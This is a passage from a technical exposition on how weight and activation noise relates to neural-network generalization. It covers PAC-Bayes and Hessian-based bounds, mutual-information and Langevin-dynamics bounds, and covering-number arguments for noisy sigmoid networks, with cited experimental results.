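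Zhang and colleagues report that their bound has the same scale as the gaps they measured, which requires the weights to stay close to where they started. After plain fine-tuning of ResNet-34 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the trace was 4,128, so with C = 1 the square root is below 1 only if the radius r is less than about 3.3. Paired noise lowered the trace to 1,728, which allows a radius of up to about 5.1. On the retina images, with 1,396 training examples and a trace of 28,607, the radius has to be below 0.22.

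In the theorem, α is the largest trace over all weights in the region and all possible examples, not the trace at the weights that training found. Strictly, then, α is small only when the region is flat everywhere, and finding one flat minimum in a region that also contains sharp ones does not lower the bound.

Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, prove a bound that looks more closely at the network that training actually produced. For each layer i, let $v_i$ be the change in its weights during fine-tuning and $H_i^+$ the Hessian for that layer with any negative eigenvalues set to zero. The bound on the gap grows with

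$$\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{\max\, v_i^\top H_i^+ v_i}{n}},$$

where the maximum is over examples. Curvature counts only in the directions in which the weights moved. Across seven fine-tuning methods, including early stopping and label smoothing, this measure followed the measured generalization gap closely. In practice, though, Ju and colleagues suggest taking the maximum over the training, validation and test sets together. That makes the measure suitable for explaining a gap, but it can't predict one before anyone sees the test data.

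### Training with more noise than the network will meet

*Incorruptible Neural Networks*, published in February 2026, uses PAC-Bayes to choose the noise level for networks whose weights will be noisy in use. The obvious choice is to train at the noise level expected in use. The theorem gives a reason to train with more. If the test loss curves upward on average around the weights, then for small noise the average test loss grows with the noise level. So for any σ_train larger than σ_test,

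$$\mathbb{E}[L_D \text{ at } \sigma_\text{test}] \le \mathbb{E}[L_D \text{ at } \sigma_\text{train}] \le \mathbb{E}[L_S \text{ at } \sigma_\text{train}] + h\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\sigma_\text{train}^2}\right),$$

where h is an increasing function. Raising σ_train raises the training loss but lowers h, so the tightest bound may lie above σ_test.

A tighter bound does not imply a lower test loss, and the theorem applies to any weights, however they were trained. The bound is also vacuous for typical networks. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.05, h stays below 1 only if the total length of the weights is below about 22. The network in the 2022 comparison of random noise with SAM had a length of 80 before training, which would make h about 3.4. The theorem therefore gives a reason to test whether noise tolerance improves generalization, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

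The experiment supports the suggestion when the noise is strong. The table gives test errors for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with noise in the weights, averaged over three training runs. In the last column, the noise starts at zero and grows with the square of the training step up to a tuned maximum.

| Noise in use | Trained at the same level | Best higher level | Growing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 21.7% |
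| 0.03 | 24.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| 0.05 | 29.6% | 29.0% | 27.6% |
| 0.07 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 34.7% |

Increasing the noise during training helped more than using a higher constant level, because it avoids the very small gradients that strong noise causes early in training. In tests with Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise, training with more noise than the network faces in use again worked best.

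The paper also simulated two kinds of analog memory chip. On the chip with large errors, training with growing noise lowered the test error from 34.4% to 25.7%. On the chip with small errors, training without noise gave a test error of 20.7%, and every version of noise training was worse, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Training noise also did not improve test error on CIFAR-100 when measured without noise, so the advantage applies to networks that will be noisy in use.

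### Fitting the noise level of each weight

Variational learning chooses the noise by optimization. It looks for the distribution q over weights that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}[\ell(v)] - \mathcal{H}(q),$$

where ℓ is the loss and the entropy $\mathcal{H}(q)$ is larger for wider distributions. As in a PAC-Bayes bound, the first term favors little noise and the second favors a lot. For independent Gaussian noise, the entropy is the sum of ln σᵢ over the weights, plus a constant. If the loss has curvature λᵢ in weight i, noise adds ½λᵢσᵢ² to the average loss, and the best level is σᵢ = 1/√λᵢ. A weight with curvature 100 gets σ = 0.1, and a weight with curvature 1 gets σ = 1.

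Calculating the curvature for every weight separately would take a lot of computation. IVON, a recent large-scale method, estimates it from the noise that training already uses. It multiplies each weight's gradient, taken at the noisy weights, by that weight's displacement and divides by σ². The result equals the curvature on average.

Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, found a second reason why noise leads to flat solutions, which involves the training steps rather than the objective. When gradient descent trains a network at a constant learning rate η, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) tends to rise to 2/η. It then hovers there because the steps become unstable at sharper points, and noise lowers this threshold.

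The simplest case is a single weight m with loss ½λm². If each step averages the gradient over N noise draws, the loss falls on average only when

$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2/N}.$$

Without noise, the threshold is the usual 2/η. With one noise draw, and noise as large as the distance to the minimum, it is 1/η. Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this result for quadratic losses with many weights, then test whether the sharpness of real networks follows it.

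Weight noise gave lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent in a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, all trained on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. In the fully connected network, the sharpness stayed close to the predicted threshold, and stronger noise or fewer noise draws lowered it further. Some runs with very strong noise diverged. IVON also reached lower sharpness than Adam, with sharpness measured relative to each optimizer's step sizes.

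Using fewer noise draws can lower sharpness, but it also makes the gradients more random, which raised test error at high noise in the CIFAR-100 sweep by Leblanc and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes bounds alone can't explain why variational learning generalizes, and that the optimizer's behavior also matters.

### The bound covers the noisy network

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of the perturbed networks. People usually deploy the clean network, which could in principle do worse than that average but tends to do better in practice. The noisy network of Dziugaite and Roy had a test error of 3.4%, against 1.8% for the original clean network. In one MNIST experiment by García-Pérez and colleagues, the test error was 16.3% with noise and 9.6% for the same network without it. The last two error rates are high for MNIST because training to minimize the bound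 kept the weights close to the prior.

One way to extend the guarantee is to take a vote among many noisy copies of the network. If the vote is wrong on an image, at least half of the copies are wrong on it, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the copies' average error. This requires no further assumptions, but the bound is twice as large and applies to the vote instead of the clean network.

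Another argument uses the assumption from *Incorruptible Neural Networks* that the test loss curves upward on average. For small noise, the clean network's test loss is then no higher than the noisy one's. Nobody can check the assumption on the whole distribution, but test error rose steadily with noise in the networks that the paper measured. Zhang and colleagues bound the clean network's loss directly by showing that noise raises the training and test losses by similar amounts, so most of the increase cancels. Both results apply to a smooth loss, but a bound on the clean network's cross-entropy also limits its error rate, because the correct class of a misclassified example has a probability of at most ½ and so a cross-entropy of at least 0.69.

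### Rescaling changes flatness but not the function

Flatness alone can't determine the gap between training and test error, because a flat minimum and a sharp one can compute the same function. In the two-weight chain, for example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction.

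The PAC-Bayes bound also depends on the distance from the prior's centre, which changes too. With the centre at zero and σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 100 at (1, 1) and about 5,000 at (10, 0.1). The bound is looser at the sharp minimum because of both its sharpness and its distance from the centre. It guarantees a small gap for a flat minimum near the prior's centre. It gives no useful guarantee for a sharp minimum, but that is not evidence that the minimum generalizes badly. Dinh's argument refutes the claim that sharp minima must generalize badly, but not the bound.

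Combining curvature with distance, as Ju and colleagues do, removes much of the problem. Each weight contributes its squared change during training times its second derivative. If the chain starts from (0, 0), the contributions are 1² × 1² = 1 for both weights at the flat minimum, and 10² × 0.1² = 1 and 0.1² × 10² = 1 at the sharp one, so the measure is the same for both minima. If training starts elsewhere, rescaling only the final weights still changes the measure.

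### Does flatness predict the gap?

Large experiments have given different answers about whether sharpness predicts generalization. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to compare over 40 possible predictors of the generalization gap, and measures based on sharpness and PAC-Bayes were among the best. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested newer models, mostly transformers, including some pretrained on other data. They found that sharpness correlated poorly with generalization and depended more on training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima did better on out-of-distribution data.

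More recent results are also mixed. When Zhang and colleagues compared five training methods on six data sets, paired noice gave the lowest trace on all six and the highest test accuracy on five. On the sixth, Caltech-256, plain training was the most accurate even though it had the highest trace, 3,674. The other four methods had traces between 2,958 and 3,339 and were 1.9 to 3.1 points less accurate. Of the three SAM variants, the one with the lowest trace was the least accurate on five of the six data sets, though only by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

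*Incorruptible Neural Networks* found that training with weight noise at σ = 0.05 led to a flatter minimum of the training loss than any of three SAM runs, but two of the SAM runs were flatter on the test loss. Late in training, the sharpness of the test loss often rose while that of the training loss fell. A bound based on training flatness would not account for these differences.

One possible reply is that most of these studies measure only flatness, while the bounds also involve distance and the number of examples. The close match that Ju and colleagues found supports this reply, but it covers only seven methods, all for fine-tuning. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that the KL penalty grows with the number of weights, while the number of directions that matter grows much more slowly. They think it very unlikely that the current theory can explain why deep learning works so well.

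## Does noise limit what the weights retain about the training data?

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training moves the weights' distribution from a prior. On average over training sets, the best possible prior is the distribution of weights that comes from drawing a fresh training set, training on it and forgetting which set it was. Write P(W) for that distribution and P(W | S) for the distribution of weights after training on a particular set S. The average KL divergence between the two is the mutual information between the weights and the data:

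$$I(W;S) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(W\mid S)\,\Vert\,P(W)\big)\big].$$

The mutual information between the weights and the training set measures how much someone who sees only the weights can learn about the training set. It is zero if training ignores the data, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Building on work by Russo and Zou, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that mutual information limits the expected generalization gap. For the 0-1 loss,

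$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_D(W)-R_S(W)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}},$$

where the average is over training sets and the randomness of training. If the weights carry 500 nats about 50,000 examples, the expected gap is at most √(500/100,000), or about 0.07.

The proof compares two kinds of pairs. In a matched pair, the weights come from training on S, so their average error on S is the training error. In a mismatched pair, the weights come from a different training set, so S is new to them and their average error on it is the error on the whole distribution. The expected gap is the difference between the two averages, and I(W;S) is the KL divergence between matched and mismatched pairs. A general inequality for KL divergences then gives, for every positive number t,

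$$I(W;S) \ge t\cdot\text{gap} - \frac{t^2}{8n}.$$

The last term comes from a limit on how much the average of n independent errors can fluctuate. Setting t = 4n·gap makes the right-hand side 2n·gap², which gives the theorem.

The theorem bounds the average gap over training sets, which can be small even if the gap is large for a few of them. Xu and Raginsky also prove a version that holds with a stated probability, but it is much weaker. With the same 500 nats and 50,000 examples, it guarantees only that the gap is below 0.63 with 95% probability.

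### Why the information can be infinite

Suppose the task is to estimate an average from 100 Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The only weight is the sample average, which varies across training sets with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without noise, training is deterministic, so P(W | S) is a single point while P(W) is spread over a continuous range. The KL divergence between them is infinite because the weight is determined to unlimited decimal places. Yet the estimate hardly overfits, with an average squared error of 0.99 on the training numbers and 1.01 on new ones.

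Gaussian noise blurs those decimal places. If training adds noise of level σ to the final weight, the information becomes

$$I(W;S) = \tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{0.01}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where 0.01 is the variance of the sample average. This is 0.35 nats at σ = 0.1 and 2.3 nats at σ = 0.01. The same formula describes a message sent over a noisy radio channel: a signal of variance s in Gaussian noise of variance σ² delivers at most ½ ln(1 + s/σ²) nats.

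Weights stored on a computer can hold only a finite amount of information about the training data even without noise, but this general limit is too loose to be useful. At 32 bits each, the 471,000 weights of Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST network could store about 10 million nats. That gives a bound of about 10 on the gap between training and test error, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

Adding noise to the data before training can also limit what the weights retain, as Xu and Raginsky mention, because the weights can't contain more information about the original data than the noisy data do. But fresh noise at every epoch weakens this limit, because each epoch adds another noisy copy. At σ = 0.1, one noisy copy of an input value with variance 1 carries 2.3 nats of information about it, and 100 copies carry 4.6.

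Another remedy is to measure the information differently. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) replaces the information about the whole training set with the information about each example separately. In the averaging problem, each number shares only 0.005 nats with the noise-free estimate, although the whole set shares an infinite amount. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) derives bounds from the information in the network's predictions, which leaves out details of the weights that don't affect the output.

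### Langevin training

Training that adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step is also called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) was the first paper to bound how much information the resulting weights contain about the training data.

Their argument treats each update as a message sent through a noisy channel. The final weights can't carry more information than the whole sequence of weights from the first step to the last. By the chain rule of mutual information, the sequence carries the sum of what each step adds, given the weights before it. When the previous weights are known, only the gradient brings in anything new about the data. The message is therefore −η∇L_B, and the noise on each of its d entries has level σ. If the gradient is never longer than g_max, the message has an average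 squared size of at most η²g_max²/d per weight. Adding up the channel formula over the d weights gives

$$\text{information per step} \le \frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\eta^2 g_{\max}^2}{d\sigma^2}\Big) \le \frac{\eta^2g_{\max}^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

After T steps, the expected gap in 0-1 loss is at most

$$\frac{\eta\, g_{\max}}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac Tn}.$$

The gradients can come from the cross-entropy even though the bound is on the 0-1 loss, because the argument uses only their length. The choice of each batch must not depend on the current weights.

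Here are some values for η = 0.1, g_max = 1, 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps:

| σ | Information per step (nats) | Total noise in each weight, if nothing pulls it back | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.22 |

Only the strongest noise gives a bound below 1, and noise that strong would probably ruin the network. Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST network had a measured train–test gap of 0.017 without noise.

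The argument applies only when each training step adds independent noise that stays in the weights. It does not cover transient weight noise, which affects the weights only through the gradient, or ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

### Counting only what a forecast would miss

Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, point out that a bound based on the largest possible gradient of a deep network isn't useful, because that gradient is enormous or even infinite. A bound based on the true mutual information between the weights and the training data would avoid this worst case, but nobody can compute it because it depends on the unknown data distribution.

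They forecast each update from part of the training data and count only the error in the forecast. Someone who knows 49,999 of the 50,000 training examples and which examples go into each batch of 100 can compute the gradient exactly unless the batch contains the missing example, which happens once in 500 steps. Even then, the missing example contributes only a hundredth of the batch gradient. Little information about that example therefore enters the weights.

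In their experiments, the squared forecast errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient lengths in earlier bounds. The bound depends on the square root of these quantities, so it shrinks by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), most later work in this line either tightened the bounds for Langevin training or developed new ones for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

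### Stopping the bound from growing with training time

The sum over steps grows for as long as training continues, even if the final weights retain nothing more. The averaging problem shows how large the difference can be. Apply Langevin training to the loss ½(w − x̄)², where x̄ is the average of the 100 numbers, with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. Each update is

$$w \leftarrow 0.9\,w + 0.1\,\bar x + \xi.$$

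The channel formula gives an upper bound of about 0.005 nats per step, or 50 nats over 10,000 steps. But because of the factor 0.9, the influence of earlier steps on the weight fades with each new step. The weight settles into a Gaussian distribution around x̄ with variance 0.053, and from then on it contains only 0.09 nats of information about the data.

For a general loss, Langevin training can settle into the Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of weights w is proportional to exp(−βL_S(w)) times a fixed prior density. The noise sets the inverse temperature β through σ² = 2η/β. For a loss between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky cite a bound of β/(2n) on the expected gap for weights drawn from this distribution, regardless of how long training took. With β = 5,000 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.05.

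The noise also worsens the fit to the training data. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, it adds 1/(2β) to the average training loss for every direction in which the loss curves. At β = 5,000, the loss rises by 0.1 for a network with 1,000 such directions and by 1 for a network with 10,000, which can then no longer fit the data at all. Raising β restores the fit but loosens the bound. Negrea and colleagues also suspect that practical training never runs long enough to reach the Gibbs distribution.

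Chen, Mo and Yang (2025), in *The Generalization Error Bound for a Stochastic Gradient Descent Family*, obtain a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps for a class of methods that includes ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They show that with a small learning rate, the final weights are approximately Gaussian even if the randomness in each gradient is not, because, as in the central limit theorem, many small random changes add up. They then apply a PAC-Bayes bound to this Gaussian, whose shape doesn't depend on how long training continues.

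Experiments tested the Gaussian approximation on three loss functions with two weights each, using uniform, exponential and binomial gradient noise. Each combination had 10,000 training runs of 10,000 steps. Statistical tests found no significant departure from a Gaussian. The theory is more limited for real networks, because the weights settle only if the loss curves upward in every direction around the minimum. In networks with flat directions, the proof needs a learning rate that shrinks over time.

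The bound also gives a reason to add Gaussian noise to the gradient. Its largest term is the distance between the minimum for the training set and the minimum for the whole distribution, measured relative to the spread of the final weights. This term can be very large if batch selection causes almost no spread in some direction, and a little noise in every direction reduces it. Chen and colleagues warn that the noise also spreads out the weights and can interfere with convergence. These effects may explain why gradient noise raised the test error on all four image data sets in the comparison by Ferianc and colleagues.

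### Adding a preference for flat minima

Plain Langevin training has no built-in preference for flat minima beyond what the Gibbs distribution provides. Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, add one by using transient and persistent weight noise in the same update:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla L_B(w+Z) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi,$$

where the entries of ξ have standard deviation 1. The transient noise Z adds the usual penalty on the Hessian trace, so training aims for the Gibbs distribution of the penalized loss. Bruno and colleagues tie the level of Z to the inverse temperature, σ = β^(−0.275), which leaves only one noise setting to tune. In their experiments, accuracy was highest when the two levels were close to this relation.

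They trained a ResNet-34 on images with many wrong labels and averaged the test accuracy over five seeds:

| Method | CIFAR-10, noisy labels | CIFAR-100, noisy labels | WebVision | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 89.3% | 58.5% | 71.9% | 22.0 |
| SAM | 91.5% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 41.3 |
| Flatness-aware Langevin | 91.4% | 61.5% | 74.0% | 23.7 |

WebVision is a set of photographs collected from the web. The method matched or beat SAM in little more than half the time. It also reached a lower Hessian trace than plain training or ordinary Langevin training.

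The theory behind it describes how close training comes to minimizing the penalized loss, not the size of the train–test gap. Its constants also grow exponentially with the number of weights, so it gives no useful numerical estimate for a real network.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

The information argument can also cover networks trained without added noise. *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (Wang and Mao, 2021) uses a construction that Neu and colleagues introduced earlier that year. It involves an imaginary second training run that uses the same gradients as the real one but adds Gaussian noise of level σ at every step. After T steps, the imaginary weights equal the real weights plus noise of variance Tσ².

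The bound on the gap has two parts. The trajectory term limits the information in the imaginary weights, as in Langevin training. The flatness term accounts for the difference in loss between the real and the imaginary weights. For a constant learning rate, the sum is approximately

$$\frac{r\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^T V_t} \;+\; \tfrac12T\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla^2L).$$

Here r is half the range of the loss. V_t is the gradient dispersion, the average squared distance between the batch gradient at step t and the average gradient. The formula assumes that noise in the final weights doesn't lower the test loss. Since the noise is imaginary, σ can take whatever value makes the sum smallest, which gives

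$$\frac32\left(\frac{r^2\eta^2\,T}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla^2L)\sum_{t=1}^T V_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

The bound on a network's gap between training and test error is therefore small if its batch gradients agree with one another during training and it ends in a flat minimum. Neu and colleagues' bound had an extra term that grew during training, and Wang and Mao removed it.

The estimated bound and the measured difference between test and training loss rose and fell together as the width of the network and the share of random labels varied, both for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Both fell as the networks got wider, whereas classical bounds usually grow with the number of weights. But the plots have a logarithmic axis, on which a bound can have nearly the same shape as the gap and still be many times larger. The bound's values are also estimates,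 with r taken from the losses that occurred during training.

When some labels were random, gradient dispersion fell while the network learned general patterns, rose when the network began to memorize the random labels, and then fell again. With a fifth of the MNIST labels randomized in both the training and test sets, shortening the gradients whenever they began to grow kept test accuracy at about 80%. Shortening them made no significant difference when the labels were clean.

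### Gaussian model perturbation

The flatness term led Wang and Mao to a training method with real noise, which they call Gaussian model perturbation. It minimizes a mixture of the clean loss and the loss under transient weight noise:

$$(1-\rho)\,L(w) + \frac{\rho}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k L(w+Z_i).$$

The experiments used ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.03, with k = 3 or 10 noise draws per step. For weak noise, the penalty is half that of ordinary weight noise at the same σ, and the clean gradient makes each step less random. With three draws, training took about 1.76 times as long as plain training.

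The table gives test errors for VGG16 (a 16-layer convolutional network) and a variant of ResNet-18, averaged over 10 runs. MixUp trains on blends of two images, and adversarial model perturbation looks for the most harmful change to the weights, much as SAM does.

| Method | VGG16, SVHN | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, SVHN | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
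| Plain training | 3.14% | 6.32% | 27.84% | 2.95% | 5.02% | 24.31% |
| Dropout | 2.96% | 6.22% | 27.72% | 2.80% | 4.86% | 24.48% |
| MixUp | 3.09% | 5.48% | 26.81% | 2.74% | 4.09% | 21.78% |
| Adversarial model perturbation | 2.73% | 5.65% | 25.60% | 2.30% | 3.97% | 21.51% |
| Gaussian, 3 draws | 2.82% | 5.67% | 25.55% | 2.57% | 4.36% | 21.95% |
| Gaussian, 10 draws | 2.91% | 5.55% | 24.91% | 2.66% | 4.29% | 21.93% |

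Gaussian model perturbation had lower error than plain training in all six columns, by more than two points on CIFAR-100. Ten draws were not consistently better than three. Worst-case perturbation was better than random noise in all three ResNet-18 columns, but the results on VGG16 were mixed.

Wang and Mao took the results for the other methods, including plain training, from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may account for part of the gain. They report no training errors for these runs, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

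### Noise between the layers

The bounds so far treat the network as a single list of weights. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, follow the information through the layers instead. Their theorem covers networks with activation noise in every layer, measured with the noise on. For the 0-1 loss, the expected gap is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big[\kappa_1\kappa_2\cdots\kappa_L\; I(X_i;W\mid Y_i) + I(Y_i;W)\Big]}.$$

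The first information term measures how much the weights reveal about input i once its label is known, and the second measures how much they reveal about the label. Each layer multiplies the first term by a factor κ between 0 and 1.

The factor measures how well the noise hides the difference between two inputs. Suppose two images produce clean activations that are a distance D apart in some layer. After the noise, each image corresponds to a Gaussian cloud, and the clouds overlap more when σ is large compared with D. If D is the largest distance possible in that layer, the factor is

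$$\kappa = 1-2Q\Big(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds x. Without noise, κ is 1 and nothing shrinks. The activations must be bounded, which excludes the ReLU.

If every activation lies in a range of length 1, such as 0 to 1, then D = √d for a layer of d neurons:

| Neurons in the layer | κ at σ = 0.3 | κ at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
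| 4 | 0.999 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(He and colleagues use √(2d) times the largest absolute activation for D. This is safe for activations between 0 and 1, but too small for functions like tanh, whose outputs run from −1 to 1 and can be 2√d apart.)

The shrinkage is negligible at ordinary widths. For the network in Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's MNIST sweep, the product of the four layers' factors at σ = 0.3 differs from 1 by about one part in 10 million. Getting κ = 0.5 in one of its 250-neuron layers would require a noise level of about 12, more than 20 times the largest activation. Dropout's shrinkage is also negligible at these widths, because its factor is 1 − p^d, the probability that at least one of the d neurons survives.

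The noise also doesn't shrink the label term, because the label never passes through the layers. In a ten-class problem, the weights could contain up to ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information about each label, which alone would put the bound above 1. The theorem is therefore useful only if the weights contain much less information about the labels than that.

He and colleagues evaluated the formula for small networks with 10 inputs, 20 or 30 hidden neurons and two outputs, without training them. Adding a narrow enough hidden layer lowered the bound, and a layer with a single neuron lowered it most. They attribute that last result to the crude limit they used for the information in the weights, and leave open how far the advantage of deep, narrow networks extends. They also suggest that a factor based on the actual distribution of inputs could be smaller than theirs, which uses the two most distant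 activations possible.

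## Can a tiny amount of noise tighten a bound without changing the network?

The MNIST sweep by Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani accompanied a theorem about networks with Gaussian noise between the layers. The theorem improves on earlier bounds of its type even when the noise is as weak as σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰, which is so small that a computer's rounding removes it. Bounds of this type hold at once for every network in a class, such as all networks of a given shape, and depend on how many different functions the class contains, whereas PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds depend on where training took the weights.

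### Counting functions

Most classes contain infinitely many functions, but many of these are nearly the same. For example, one class consists of the functions that multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a weight w, also between 0 and 1. If an error of 0.05 in the output doesn't matter, the ten functions with w = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 can stand in for the whole class. Such a list is called a cover, and the covering number N is the length of the shortest cover for a given tolerance ε, which is 0.05 here. For networks, the tolerance usually applies to the outputs on a set of n inputs, and N is the largest covering number over all such sets.

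A short cover limits the gap. Pick one function before seeing any data, and suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. The chance that its loss on n random examples differs by more than t from its loss on the whole distribution is at most 2exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one of N functions is at most N times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ gives a limit that holds for the whole list with probability 1 − δ:

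$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Every other function in the class is within ε of one on the list, so its gap is at most t + 2ε if the loss changes no faster than the output. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the ten functions above give a bound of 0.008 + 0.1 = 0.108. Reducing ε to 0.001 requires 500 functions, but this raises t only to 0.010 and lowers the bound to 0.012. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, a very large cover can still give a useful bound.

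For classifiers, a tiny change in the scores can flip the 0-1 loss, so Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani use the ramp loss, which is never lower than the 0-1 loss. With their margin of 0.1, the ramp loss changes at most 20 times as fast as the scores, so the cover needs a tolerance 20 times finer. The best cover also usually depends on the inputs. This makes the proof longer and the constants larger, but the bound still grows with √(ln N/n).

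### Two simple classes can combine into a complicated one

A deep network feeds the output of each layer into the next, but Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani show that multiplying the layers' covering numbers does not, in general, bound the covering number of the whole network. Suppose the function 1/y follows the multiplication by w. The class containing only 1/y has a covering number of 1, and the multiplications need only ten functions at ε = 0.05. At the input x = 0.5, the weights 0.001 and 0.0001 give 0.0005 and 0.00005, which are almost equal, but 1/y turns them into 2,000 and 20,000. Any finite list of weights has a smallest one, and a much smaller weight gives an output far from those of all the listed weights. The combined class therefore has an infinite covering number.

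The same problem can occur when the final outputs are only 0 or 1. In another of their examples, the first class contains every function that shifts each input by at most a tiny amount, so one function approximates them all. The second class contains threshold functions, which output 1 if the input is at least some number a and 0 otherwise. On m inputs, these can produce only m + 1 output patterns. But if the inputs lie close together near the threshold, a function from the first class can push each one to either side, so the combination can produce all 2^m patterns. For 20 inputs, the separate covering numbers are 1 and 21, and the combined one is 1,048,576.

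In both examples, the second function magnifies differences that were too small to matter in the first. The usual remedy is to limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference. In a neural network this constant grows with the size of the weights and multiplies from layer to layer. A sigmoid neuron with very large weights is almost a threshold function, so networks have the same problem unless their weights are limited.

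### Noise hides small differences

Gaussian noise between the two functions hides a small difference before the second function can magnify it. Total variation distance measures how well it does so. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event A:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions that never overlap have a distance of 1.

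Suppose the first layers of two networks produce outputs a distance D apart for the same input. Noise of level σ turns each output into a Gaussian cloud. The KL divergence between the clouds is D²/(2σ²), by the same calculation as in the PAC-Bayes bound. A general inequality, $d_{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, then gives

$$d_{TV} \le \frac{D}{2\sigma}.$$

If two networks' outputs are 0.001 apart and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ = 0.05, the total variation distance between their noisy outputs is at most 0.01, so someone who sees one noisy output and guesses which network produced it will be right at most 50.5% of the time.

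Later layers can't increase this distance. Any event about the final output, such as "the output is above 2,000", happens exactly when the noisy value lies in the set of values for which the later layers produce such an output. The two networks' probabilities for that set differ by at most 0.01, so their probabilities for the event do too. This is true even if the later layers compute 1/y, apply a threshold or have huge weights. It is also true if they add fresh noise, because the argument holds for each draw of that noise and therefore on average.

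Suppose we replace the layers of a four-layer network with their nearest stand-ins, one at a time from first to last. If each replacement adds an error of at most 0.01 in total variation distance, the total error is at most 0.04. The number of possible stand-in networks is the product of the four layers' covering numbers.

The last step goes from distributions back to the noisy network's average output, the quantity in the theorem. If an output lies between 0 and 1, two distributions at a distance of 0.04 have averages at most 0.04 apart. For a list of ten such outputs, the averages are at most 0.04 × √10, or about 0.13, apart. This step requires bounded outputs, so it does not apply to the 1/y example, whose average over the noise does not exist. Threshold functions are bounded, and with noise of σ = 0.05 on the input, their average output rises with a slope of at most 8 instead of jumping.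 The noise thus gives a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the weights.

### The theorem for deep sigmoid networks

For every layer after the first, the proof needs a cover that works for all possible distributions of noisy inputs. A sigmoid layer without noise has no finite cover of this kind. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's main technical result is that noise on the layer's input and output makes the cover finite, however large the weights are.

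Very large weights all behave alike, so the cover doesn't need a separate element for each one. A sigmoid neuron with one input and a weight of a million outputs almost exactly 0 or 1 unless the input is within about five millionths of the neuron's threshold. Noise with σ = 0.05 puts the input in that zone less than once in 10,000 draws. Increasing the weight to ten million makes the zone even narrower, so it rarely changes the output noticeably.

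Consider a network with L layers, where p₀ is the number of inputs and p_i the number of neurons in layer i, and add noise after every layer. The theorem, with a standard cover for the first layer, gives

$$\ln N \le p_0p_1\ln\frac{eLn\sqrt{p_L}}{2\varepsilon\sigma} + \sum_{i=2}^{L} p_{i-1}p_i\,\ln\frac{C_i}{\varepsilon^{3/2}\sigma^2}.$$

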